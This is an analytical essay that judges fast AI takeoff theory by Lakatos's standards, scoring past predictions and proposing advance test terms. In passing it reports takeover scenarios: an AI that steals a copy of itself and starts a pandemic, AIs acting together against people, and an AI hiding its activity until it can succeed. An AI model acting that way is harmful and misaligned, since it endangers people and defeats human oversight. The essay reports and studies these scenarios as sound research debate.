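Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Byrnes depends on how many chips the first human-level version needs. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's skill at Go rose by two to four human standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player to far above the best person is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates requires 30 to 300 times the computation. For AI that is matching top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at that rate the same gain requires nearly 40,000 times the computation. If the first version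 already fills a data centre, nobody can quickly supply that much more. If it runs on one chip, a large AI company could supply it at once, and Byrnes would be right about the speed even if Greenblatt is right about how much AI improves with each increase in computation.

Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution can keep an innovation only if it is useful straight away, so the brain must contain many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. On this view, researchers who had found only some of them would already have a working but weaker AI. A second participant replied that if you copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. That seems a fair reply if researchers copy the brain, but not if they discover the innovations one by one.

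Greenblatt's figure of 3 per cent covers only the two-week scenario in Byrnes's theory, for a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips, about $1 million worth. The team would also have to succeed before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI, and at a time when other groups were not deliberately holding back. The figure excludes a takeoff lasting a year, which Byrnes would count as a success. Greenblatt gave 10 per cent to a sudden advance, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20 per cent to one at any time before extreme superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety underrate the possibility.

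The theory has one serious weakness as a prediction. Byrnes starts counting person-years when the new AI does impressive things that language models cannot do. As language models improve, that starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so the gap shrinks whether or not he is right about brains. He could fix this by starting the count when the new AI does impressive things that language models could not do in mid-2025, when he made the claim.

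His predictions about language models are easier to check, and the results so far are mixed. He expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like search engines and programming software, but by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. The test he set was much harder, though. He said that language models would never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and even at Anthropic, Claude did none of its research with full autonomy. In July 2026 he added a note defending his view that the new AI would need little research.

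Byrnes's theory is best classed as a new theory rather than a rescue of the old one. He had been writing about brain-like AI since at least April 2022, he explains why language models should be an exception, and his theory rules out many outcomes, though none of the predictions specific to it have come true yet. The best objection is that he presents it as a defence of the old scenario and that others can use it as a rescue. Someone who expected takeoff from AI in general, and decided that language models were the wrong kind only after they failed to take off, would be barring an exception after the fact.

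### A lead that opens later, or that nobody holds alone

Early supporters gave the impression that one project would be well ahead before takeoff began, but by 2026 three companies were taking turns in first place. One response is that the lead opens only after takeoff starts. Martin quotes a scenario in which the top AI companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves, and the leader is a year ahead of the next project. Spies and leaks then cut the lead to six months, but research is so fast by then that six months are worth as much as 15 to 150 years were during the Industrial Revolution.

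For that to be true, research must be running 30 to 300 times as fast as it did then. The general rule is:

lead in progress = lead in time × speed of progress

Rivals can therefore fall further behind in ability even as the number of months separating them from the leader shrinks. At those speeds, even a one-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of 2.5 to 25 years.

Yudkowsky had already linked the decisive lead to takeoff when he debated Hanson in 2011, so he did not invent this answer to explain away the close race. It also predicts that as AI does more of the research, the gap in ability between first and second place will grow and the leaders will become more secretive. These changes could be observed before anyone takes over the world, but neither had clearly happened by late 2026, though people still led most of the research.

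Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could stop such a lead from mattering by using up the opportunities that a dangerous AI would need, such as badly protected computers, cheap chips and profitable trades that nobody has made yet. Byrnes doubts that this would work. He argues that even if AI took three or five steps to go from roughly its present level to superintelligence, at least one step would open up so many new opportunities that the first AI to take it could overpower everything that came before. That is plausible with five steps, but the likelihood of a decisive lead depends on how smooth progress is. If there were a hundred small steps, each would open up much less, and rivals would have time to follow.

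Yudkowsky and Soares go further by allowing that there may be no single winner. They write in their book that "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough", and that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment to act together. In the supplement they call the number of comparable AIs "a hard call". Yudkowsky had considered a joint takeoff in 2013, so the idea also predates the close race.

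But this revision changes the claim about a decisive lead, which used to mean that one project dominated the others. If thousands of AIs act together, they dominate people, and the race between companies is no longer evidence for or against the theory. Vasquez would object if anyone counted one winner, a few winners and no winner all as successes for the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have instead stopped making a firm prediction.

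The claim that the lead opens later is a legitimate clarification that nobody has been able to test properly, and the joint version is a withdrawal. One objection to calling it a withdrawal is that the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still describes how one company's AI might "separate from the pack", and a colleague thinks a single winner is still Yudkowsky's default guess. But Yudkowsky does not rely on that guess, so its success or failure should count little for or against him.

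### Whether the 2025 book needs fast takeoff

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that "Takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome". They think rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. *Contra Collier on IABIED* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until it had already won.

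Collier was not convinced. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and she argued that this makes sense only if the dangerous AI differs radically from everything before it. If AI improves continuously, people can practise on weaker systems. In the discussion under the reply, she later conceded that it was inaccurate to say the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Kraus (2025) raised the same problem in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, where he could not find a clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is not.

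The colleague answered by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People would have only one chance to deflect it, however much they already knew about spacecraft, because if they failed, nobody would be left to try again.

Even if AI improves slowly and without sudden jumps, some system will be the first able to take over the world, and if it does, there is no second attempt. But this does not mean the first attempt will fail. Suppose engineers drive lorries over a bridge, each a kilogram heavier than the last. One lorry will be the first that the bridge cannot hold, but the engineers will have learned a lot from the earlier crossings about when to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason why experience with weaker AI will not be enough. A sudden jump would be one. Another, which the colleague mentions and which could apply at any speed of progress, is that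 an AI may not try to take over until it can succeed, so tests on weaker systems would miss the problem.

Collier and Will MacAskill object to the claim that ruin is nearly certain, which is harder to defend if progress is slow and continuous. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill pointed out that the book's authors are not arguing for a 10 per cent chance of ruin. He also denied believing that everything would be "totally fine" as long as AI kept to its current trends, and he wants to slow the intelligence explosion. Collier also accepts that the danger is unacceptably high.

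The table separates three things people might mean when they discuss whether the argument needs fast takeoff. The numbers are illustrative, and all assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

| Role of fast takeoff | Chance of disaster if takeoff is fast | Chance of disaster if it is slow | Overall, if fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3 | Overall, if it has a probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
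| The argument depends on it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| It makes disaster more likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| It makes no difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the view in the bottom row. Their critics seem closer to the middle row, where evidence against fast takeoff lowers the risk somewhat but leaves most of it. Hardly anyone in this dispute holds the view in the top row, so refuting fast takeoff would not refute the book. Takeoff speed still affects what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, because they argue that takeoff might be fast and that this is a reason to act soon.

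If Yudkowsky and Soares can reach their conclusion without fast takeoff, their argument improves, because it relies on a weaker premise that is more likely to be true. Fast takeoff itself is no better supported. The predictions Yudkowsky made from it still failed, and a disaster caused by a slowly developed superintelligence would not count in its favor. A supporter who responds to those failures by saying that the book does not depend on fast takeoff may be right about the book, but is no longer defending the theory.

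## Counting new predictions against those of rival theories

Lakatos thought that every research programme has unexplained failures at every stage, so a list of one programme's failures cannot show that people should leave it. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity for half a century after they knew it didn't fit Mercury's orbit, because no other theory did better. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) argued that experiments come to be seen as crucial after supporters of one programme have explained the result and gone on to other successes, while supporters of the other have only made excuses. Textbooks instead describe these experiments as deciding between two theories on the spot.

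The same rules therefore apply to gradualist theory as to fast takeoff. Its predictions count from the date they were published, its failed predictions count against it, and neither theory gets credit for a result that both predicted.

### What gradualists predict

Hanson and Christiano both expect AI's effects to grow gradually across many developers. Hanson reasons from economic history, in which useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that spread between firms, while Christiano reasons from how engineers improve things. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and the economy would already grow almost as fast with that one as it would with the better one. He also argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost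 certainly profitable for someone to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AI that could only transform the world.

In line-by-line comments on the essay in 2021, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will come first but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first program for predicting the shapes of proteins, led to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

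These examples show that small differences in technology can have large effects. But most of them are single products, and Christiano was writing about an industry. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest invention.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave another reason to expect smooth effects. He argued that a partly capable AI is already useful because people will do whatever it cannot yet do. Yudkowsky replied in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) that he believed something similar but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if people have to fill the gaps, early AI adds only a little to what they could already do, and it has little effect on the economy until it can work without them.

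### The output test

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, because otherwise any four years containing the one-year doubling would count. The test covers the years before powerful AI exists, and Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the real disagreement is about those years.

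History gives Christiano some support. His post *Hyperbolic growth*, which explains how economic history shaped his view, lists how many years each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. No doubling on the list took less than a third as long as the one before it, so growth never sped up fourfold from one doubling to the next.

Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched longer records for exceptions and found a possible one around 9000 BC. Output seems to have doubled in about 6,000 years around that time, although it had probably not doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. Records that old are very sparse, but the possible exception coincides with the start of farming, which was a completely new way of producing things, as many people expect AI to be.

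The test has a weakness, which is that it measures the economy and not AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and fail it anyway. Suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Year | Everything else | AI's contribution | World output |
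|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 1 | 104 |
| 2 | 106 | 10 | 116 |
| 3 | 109 | 100 | 209 |
| 4 | 113 | 1,000 | 1,113 |

The first one-year doubling begins just after year 2, when output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years earlier. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout. If AI's contribution had tripled every year instead, output would have doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and the takeoff would have counted as slow.

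### Scoring the 2008 debate

The most careful comparison of the two sides' records is a 2023 review by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. To avoid cherry-picking, 1a3orn took the predictions from a single document, the volume of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, which covers 2008 to 2013. The review includes only questions on which the following fifteen years produced strong evidence, and mostly claims that an author made several times. For each question, 1a3orn asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

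| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Whose prediction was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky's |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky's |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson's |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson's |
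| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson's |
| Can AI do without the knowledge people have built up? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Does human-level AI need only a few big insights? | Yes | No, many small ones | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but that a reader who weighted the questions differently could call the result a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Hanson's predictions from ordinary economics had held up well, including his prediction that competing designs would converge. Yudkowsky's predictions about computing power, which he drew from human evolution, mostly had not held up well.

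Hanson's two failures were substantial. Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. Hanson later wrote a book about a society of such copies, but emulation looked as distant in 2023 as it had in 2008. He had also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but the leading models work without it. Cyc's failure hurts his case more, because he had used Cyc to argue that AI needs a great store of knowledge assembled piece by piece, and language models acquired theirs by training on text.

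Readers challenged several of the verdicts. One would have given Yudkowsky the question about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Others cited experiments in which researchers combined two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only when the two began their training together. On computing power, one reader suggested that researchers in 2008 might have invented today's methods if someone had sent them today's chips, but might also have got a long way with their own computers if someone had sent them only today's research papers. Another reader thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson, whose view implied that engineers would have to build each skill separately and that a general model like GPT-4 should not work.

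The third and fourth questions in the table also overlap heavily, as 1a3orn noted. If they count as one, the five clear results become four, two for each side, and the verdict depends on whether the question about computing power matters more than the one about Cyc. It probably does, because the case for a sudden takeoff rested partly on the claim that a team could manage without much hardware, while hardly anything in gradualism depends on Cyc.

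The readers who doubted the verdict on sharing were right that models rarely exchange knowledge directly. But Hanson's broader point was that no project could keep its improvements to itself, and the close race of 2026 fits that better than it fits Yudkowsky's picture of incompatible projects. This is evidence against one project gaining a decisive lead. It is much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be abrupt, because a whole industry with shared methods could still take off within months.

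In 2021, Yudkowsky recalled arguing against Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and he thought general models such as GPT-3 had proved him right. 1a3orn also searched the debate for this argument and could not find it. The closest passage predicts that a human-level AI would work across many fields, but not that its design would be simple. Yudkowsky may have made the argument somewhere else, but this is a good reason to score predictions from the text of the debate rather than from anyone's memory of it.

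### The olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. In November 2021, after a long search for something they disagreed about, Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the question of whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own forecast as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16 per cent.

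Models from OpenAI and Google both reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The likelihood ratio is 16 ÷ 8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1 to 1, in Christiano's favour, because both had thought failure likely.

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30 per cent to 50. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, a large concession for the best-known gradualist to make over a mathematics contest. In the same post, however, he wrote that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proof and there was no trend to extrapolate.

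His second statement seems closer to the truth. Neither theory's core implies anything about when AI will solve olympiad problems, and Christiano called the forecast a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. AI had reached the silver standard in 2024, so gold was the next step rather than a sudden jump. Christiano was wrong about the date, but he could still be right that progress is smooth. People often confuse timing with smoothness because Christiano had long expected progress to be both smooth and fairly slow.

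Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned before the 2025 contest that even a gold medal might mean little. If the problems suited brute force, a specialized program such as Google's AlphaProof could win without much creativity. The 2025 winners were language models, so the result is better evidence that AI in general had improved, though it is not evidence of a jump.

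The prediction was also not very novel. When Christiano published the forecasts, one reader thought that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, because he had hoped Yudkowsky would have the unusual opinion. Yudkowsky deserves credit for beating Christiano, but many people who did not believe in fast takeoff would have beaten Christiano too.

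### Whether a theory needs advance predictions

Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued two months earlier about whether such contests are the right way to judge a deep theory. They were discussing expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky relies on this theory when he argues that powerful AI will pursue goals relentlessly. The theory is separate from the claim of fast takeoff, but supporters of fast takeoff could borrow his way of defending it.

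Ngo asked for a successful prediction that someone had made with the theory. Yudkowsky answered that its most important predictions are things everyone already knows, such as that people want some things more than others. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. This impresses nobody because it is common sense, but it is strong evidence, because if evolution had not shaped our minds, we might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Someone who accepts only surprising predictions ignores such evidence.

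He also argued that people who refuse to reason from a theory about natural selection and human thought, the only two processes known to produce anything like general intelligence, will still have expectations about AI. Those expectations will come from some other theory that they have never stated or tested. One reader added that some theories rest on deeper facts. A physicist who understands why energy is conserved can reject a perpetual-motion machine without needing a new prediction first, and a critic has to say which step of the reasoning is wrong.

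Ngo agreed that old evidence counts, but he worried that intelligent people have often been badly mistaken about how well a theory fits what they already know. He thought advance prediction was almost the only reliable protection against this, and having just two cases made him want such predictions more. He also argued that a deep theory ought to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory was when it led to the central limit theorem. In the discussion that followed, he said he wanted predictions mainly to find out whether an idea was precise enough for other people to use. Someone could describe AI as the next stage of capitalism and make almost any event fit, and without a test, an outsider cannot tell such a metaphor from a real theory.

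John Wentworth, another researcher, then did roughly what Ngo had asked. He predicted that bacteria don't waste energy turning one chemical into another and back again. More generally, he predicted that every chemical in the cell should have a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If biologists found an exception, they should look for a benefit to the cell that they had missed, as Le Verrier looked for a missed explanation in the case of Uranus. If they found none, the exception would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful, although a successful prediction would be evidence about bacteria and not about takeoff.

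Yudkowsky was right that a fact can support a theory even if everyone already knew it, as long as nobody adjusted the theory to fit. But no previously known fact supports fast takeoff as well as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory. The best candidate is the enormous difference between what people and chimpanzees achieve, but Christiano can account for that too, so it gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

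Yudkowsky also asked whether Ngo had held *Takeoff speeds* to the same standard, which was a fair complaint. Much of that essay explains why gradualists need not account for the speed of human evolution, and in 2021 it had no confirmed predictions, although Christiano had at least published a test that he could fail.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular, and said that his theory did not imply he should know. Ngo himself predicted that AI could do mathematics by "shallow" pattern-matching, much as it had learned to play Go. AI has since done mathematics well beyond olympiad problems, but Yudkowsky had also expected mathematics to be shallower than science, so this result favours neither of them.

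Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-5, if it were just a larger GPT-3, would write correct scientific papers. If some AI did write them, he would suspect that its training had produced deep thought after all. That answer is hard to test, because he gave no way to measure depth apart from what the AI achieves. But he also said that an AI able to do such work would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe. Someone could turn that into a testable prediction by specifying a scientific achievement and the danger that should accompany it.

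### Whether gradualists have patched their theory too

Gradualists have made the same kind of repairs as their opponents. By 2011 Cyc still learned slowly, and Hanson suggested that it might not contain enough knowledge yet, or that Lenat had collected the wrong kind. This let him keep his view that knowledge matters most, but he did not say how much would be enough.

Hanson faced another awkward result in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took only a few days to become better at Go than any person, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said that this looked nothing like Hanson's theory. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. Yudkowsky then sensibly asked his opponents to write down whatever new assumption they were relying on, such as that the real world is much harder to learn than a board game, and to watch for evidence against it. The most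 general models of the next few years did learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gave Hanson some support, though he had not predicted language models either.

Christiano's theory may soon need a larger revision. METR estimated in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. World output, however, had not clearly departed from its trend. If AI takes over research before it does much for the rest of the economy, output could stay close to its trend until it doubles within a year. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition.

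Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing on its existing trend because, as he told Ngo in 2021, he thought laws and bureaucracy hold back growth more than a lack of technology does. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and builders could already make cheap houses, but rules prevent people from benefiting, and AI would run into the same rules. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said this argument moved him somewhat towards fast takeoff as Christiano defines it. Ngo doubted that regulation was strict enough to have such a large effect.

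If the output test failed, a gradualist might reply that AI itself had improved gradually. That could be true, and it would not be an excuse from those gradualists who warned beforehand that the measure was weak. But Christiano also predicted that weaker AI would transform the world first, and he would have been wrong about that. The failed test would not automatically count as a success for fast takeoff either. In the example with tenfold growth, AI takes years to go from a thousandth of the economy to most of it, so a takeoff can fail Christiano's test and still be much too slow for the middle core.

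Christiano sketched a bet that would show the difference sooner. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the world economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. Christiano admitted the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could collect only shortly before he expected the world to end.

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated *r* from the history of Stockfish, has made forecasts that people can score much earlier. In November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

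A median of 2040 leaves plenty of time for output to double over four years first, but an explosion before 2029 leaves almost none. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2029 and output grew by 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, the world economy would have to grow by about 37 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028 for the takeoff to count as slow by Christiano's test. So unless superhuman AI takes several years to affect output, Erdil's 20 per cent is also roughly a forecast of fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

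Supporters of fast takeoff are harder to score. Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeoff is probable but give no date, and Davidson is undecided about whether progress will accelerate once AI does the research. If a supporter gave a 60 per cent chance to the event that Erdil puts at 20 per cent, the result would favour the supporter by 3 to 1 if the event happened and Erdil by 2 to 1 if it didn't. Even then, the score would partly reflect who was right about the date. To compare their views on speed alone, both would have to estimate how long AI will take to far surpass human ability once it does nearly all AI research.

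## Judging a theory whose main claim is still untested

Lakatos's two labels, progressive and degenerating, work best for programmes whose main predictions people have been able to check. Astronomers, for example, looked for the predicted planets Neptune and Vulcan and found only Neptune. The main claim of fast takeoff is about what happens after AI takes over AI research, which it has not done by late 2026. Applying either label now would mean crediting or faulting the programme for a prediction that nobody has checked.

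### How long supporters may wait

Lakatos did not expect theories to be judged quickly. The kinetic theory, which says that heat is the motion of molecules, lagged for decades behind a rival that described heat without mentioning molecules. It overtook the rival only in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid. Lakatos suggested judging a young programme as if its strong rival did not exist. If it would then count as progressive, he thought people should shelter it for a while. Fast takeoff might pass this test, since without gradualism it alone would get credit for predicting that AI would speed up AI research. But the argument for fast takeoff dates from 1965, so it is hard to call the programme young.

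Programmes can also recover after being judged to be degenerating. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, compared two research programmes that tried to explain why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests. He concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos, the positions reversed thirteen years later, when James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, a rise that heredity could not explain.

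If programmes can recover, it is unclear when anyone may give up on them. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is open to the objection "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A ten-year limit would condemn a programme that would have recovered in the eleventh year. Lakatos had accused Popper of rejecting theories too soon, and a time limit could lead to the same mistake after a longer wait. Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standards, and Feyerabend thought they became a "verbal ornament".

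Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. He held that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as it can be rational to play a risky game. In his words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk", so the scores of both sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

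In the same reply, however, Lakatos wrote that journals should reject most papers by supporters of a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund their work. If funders had acted on Urbach's verdict, they would have stopped funding the programme that was about to recover.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests comparing Lakatos's criteria to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them, and it treats Feyerabend's objection as unanswered. The objection probably is unanswered as a general problem. But a public score can still matter even if it can't force anyone to abandon a theory, just as farmers stop relying on a weather forecaster who is usually wrong.

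Feyerabend's question of how long to wait before giving up on a theory is also easier to answer for fast takeoff than for most theories, because the theory sets a time limit. Takeoff should last days to months once AI does AI research largely by itself. If it is still not complete five years after that point, it was not a fast takeoff. But the theory sets no limit on how long AI may take to reach that point, so supporters could postpone the test indefinitely.

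### Stagnant programmes

*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a third category for programmes that lack evidence through no fault of their own. Lakatos once used "stagnating" to mean degenerating, but Branahl uses "stagnant" for a neutral state in which no relevant evidence is coming in, so nobody can tell whether the programme is promising.

His main examples come from physics. Some theories that unify three of the fundamental forces predict particles at energies of around 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts. Today's colliders reach roughly 10⁴, and a proposed successor might reach 10⁵ in about forty years. Physicists may therefore have already written down the correct theory without any way of finding out.

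A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

1. It has made no empirical progress for so long that its own researchers see this as a problem.
2. No rival programme is making progress.
3. Limits outside the researchers' control prevent them from testing it. Branahl calls such limits benign, in contrast to malign ones such as bad methods.
4. The programme is valuable enough for people to continue it.

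Branahl does not say how many years count as too long, because this differs between fields. He concedes that "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins."

The middle core of fast takeoff, the claim that takeoff will last only days to months, meets the first condition. Gradualists also expected the wider programme's successes, such as AI speeding up AI research. But evidence has counted against Yudkowsky's early assumptions about small teams, modest hardware and lack of warning. Branahl's "stagnant" category is for programmes that receive no evidence, so it cannot cover those assumptions. At most, it applies to the claim about how long takeoff will last, not to the whole theory as Yudkowsky held it in 2008.

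The second condition is harder to meet. Branahl says a stagnant theory becomes a degenerating one when a rival is progressing, and Lakatos thought much the same. If one side keeps predicting new facts that the other can only explain afterwards, the first side's progress is part of what makes the second side degenerate. Gradualists make claims about the years before takeoff that people can check now, and several have held up, including their expectation of heavy investment.

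A supporter of fast takeoff could appeal to a looser version of the condition. String theory and loop quantum gravity are competing attempts to combine gravity with quantum physics, and Branahl allows both to count as stagnant. Physicists can test neither, and theoretical progress in one does not undermine the other. Similarly, gradualists have no direct evidence about how fast AI will improve once it has taken over AI research.

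This defence is only partly successful, because gradualists' successes do count against fast takeoff. If weaker AI transforms the world first, the later takeoff will be less sudden. The fairest approach is to judge the years before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff itself. Gradualists are ahead on the earlier period, and fast-takeoff theorists have mostly explained those successes after the fact. Both sides are stagnant on the speed of takeoff, since they are waiting for the same evidence.

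As for the third condition, nobody can observe a laboratory run by AI before one exists. This is an outside limit, though a much weaker one than in particle physics. If the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic keeps rising as it did in 2026, the wait may be only a year or two. Secrecy is a less natural obstacle, since companies already have much of the relevant data and could release it.

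Supporters of fast takeoff are responsible for vague wording in their theory. Nobody can test a theory that gives no threshold or time period, even after the evidence arrives. Branahl thinks particle physicists may need to remove the degenerating parts of their programme before they can call the rest stagnant. Supporters of fast takeoff would likewise have to drop the failed assumptions and state the remaining claim precisely.

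The fast-takeoff theory easily meets the fourth condition, since many people work on the question and much depends on the answer. That does not make the theory more likely to be true. Any theory that predicts a catastrophe would meet this condition, so meeting it should not excuse failing to meet the others.

### Whether a single event can test a theory

A critic might object that Lakatos's criteria do not apply to fast takeoff at all. Newton's programme produced one prediction after another, but AI will advance from human level to far beyond it at most once, so predicting that advance may be more like predicting the fall of an empire than the orbit of a planet.

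Lakatos might have sympathized somewhat with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says he probably agreed with Popper that nobody can predict the broad course of history. If so, no progressive programme could predict the fate of capitalism. At most, someone could offer a conditional theory, such as the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality is likely to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to act.

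A prediction of a single event can be an excellent test, and Lakatos thought the return of Halley's comet was one. The return was so informative because Halley had predicted it from general laws that also applied to planets and moons. Supporters of fast takeoff have no laws with a comparable record in other cases.

Fast-takeoff theorists have a conditional theory, like Piketty's, with consequences that researchers can measure many times. Whenever a company's software efficiency doubles, they can compare the time it took with the time for the previous doubling. Ten doublings at one company give nine comparisons, and ten at each of four companies would give thirty-six. With each new model, researchers can also measure how far the second-placed company is behind the first. These measurements would not be fully independent, because companies use similar chips and methods, but they would be far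 more informative than one event.

This reply works well for Eth and Davidson, whose central number, *r*, describes the returns to research whether people or machines do it. It is weaker for Byrnes, who expects a different kind of AI to take off, and for Yudkowsky when he compares AI to a reactor that suddenly becomes critical. On their accounts, measurements made below the threshold reveal little about what happens above it, so the critic's objection is a serious one against those versions until someone crosses the threshold.

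Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their company Mechanize, argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent AI. They were criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what AI will want, not the pair's views on takeoff speed. Supporters of fast takeoff can answer the same objection by setting the terms of a test in advance.

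### A specimen of advance terms

Popper wanted theorists to name an observation that would make them abandon their theory. Lakatos replied that some Newtonians would have been as baffled by this request as some Marxists were. Terms set before a test can avoid this problem if they cover only how the result will be scored. If the result goes against the theory, its supporters may keep working on it, as long as they acknowledge the loss.

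If a theory's supporters will not draft the terms for judging it, opponents can. Lakatos mentions that Newton worked out Descartes's theory, in which whirlpools of matter carry the planets round the Sun, to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws. It would be better for both sides to agree on the wording, though, because a critic's version may leave out something supporters consider essential.

The example below is original to this report. None of the people or organizations mentioned has agreed to it, and its numbers are debatable. It scores the speed of takeoff separately from the decisive lead.

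| Term | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At one company, AI leads at least 95 per cent of AI research tasks, weighted by how long people would need for them. People then withdraw from a random half of the projects for two months, except to approve spending and safety. Those projects achieve at least 90 per cent as much as the others. |
| Result for fast takeoff | The company's software efficiency doubles at least ten times. The second five doublings take at most two-thirds as long as the first five. By the end, AI also solves most of a sealed set of research problems that leading human teams failed to solve in six months. |
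| Result against fast takeoff | Efficiency doubles fewer than ten times, and the second half of the doublings takes longer than the first half. |
| Result for a decisive lead | The leader finishes at least four doublings ahead of the next company, and at least twice as far ahead as it began. |
| Result against a decisive lead | The leader finishes less than two doublings ahead. |
| Any other result | Undecided. |
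| Period | Twelve months from the day the judges confirm the trigger, with no extension. The test lapses if no company meets the trigger by the end of 2030. |
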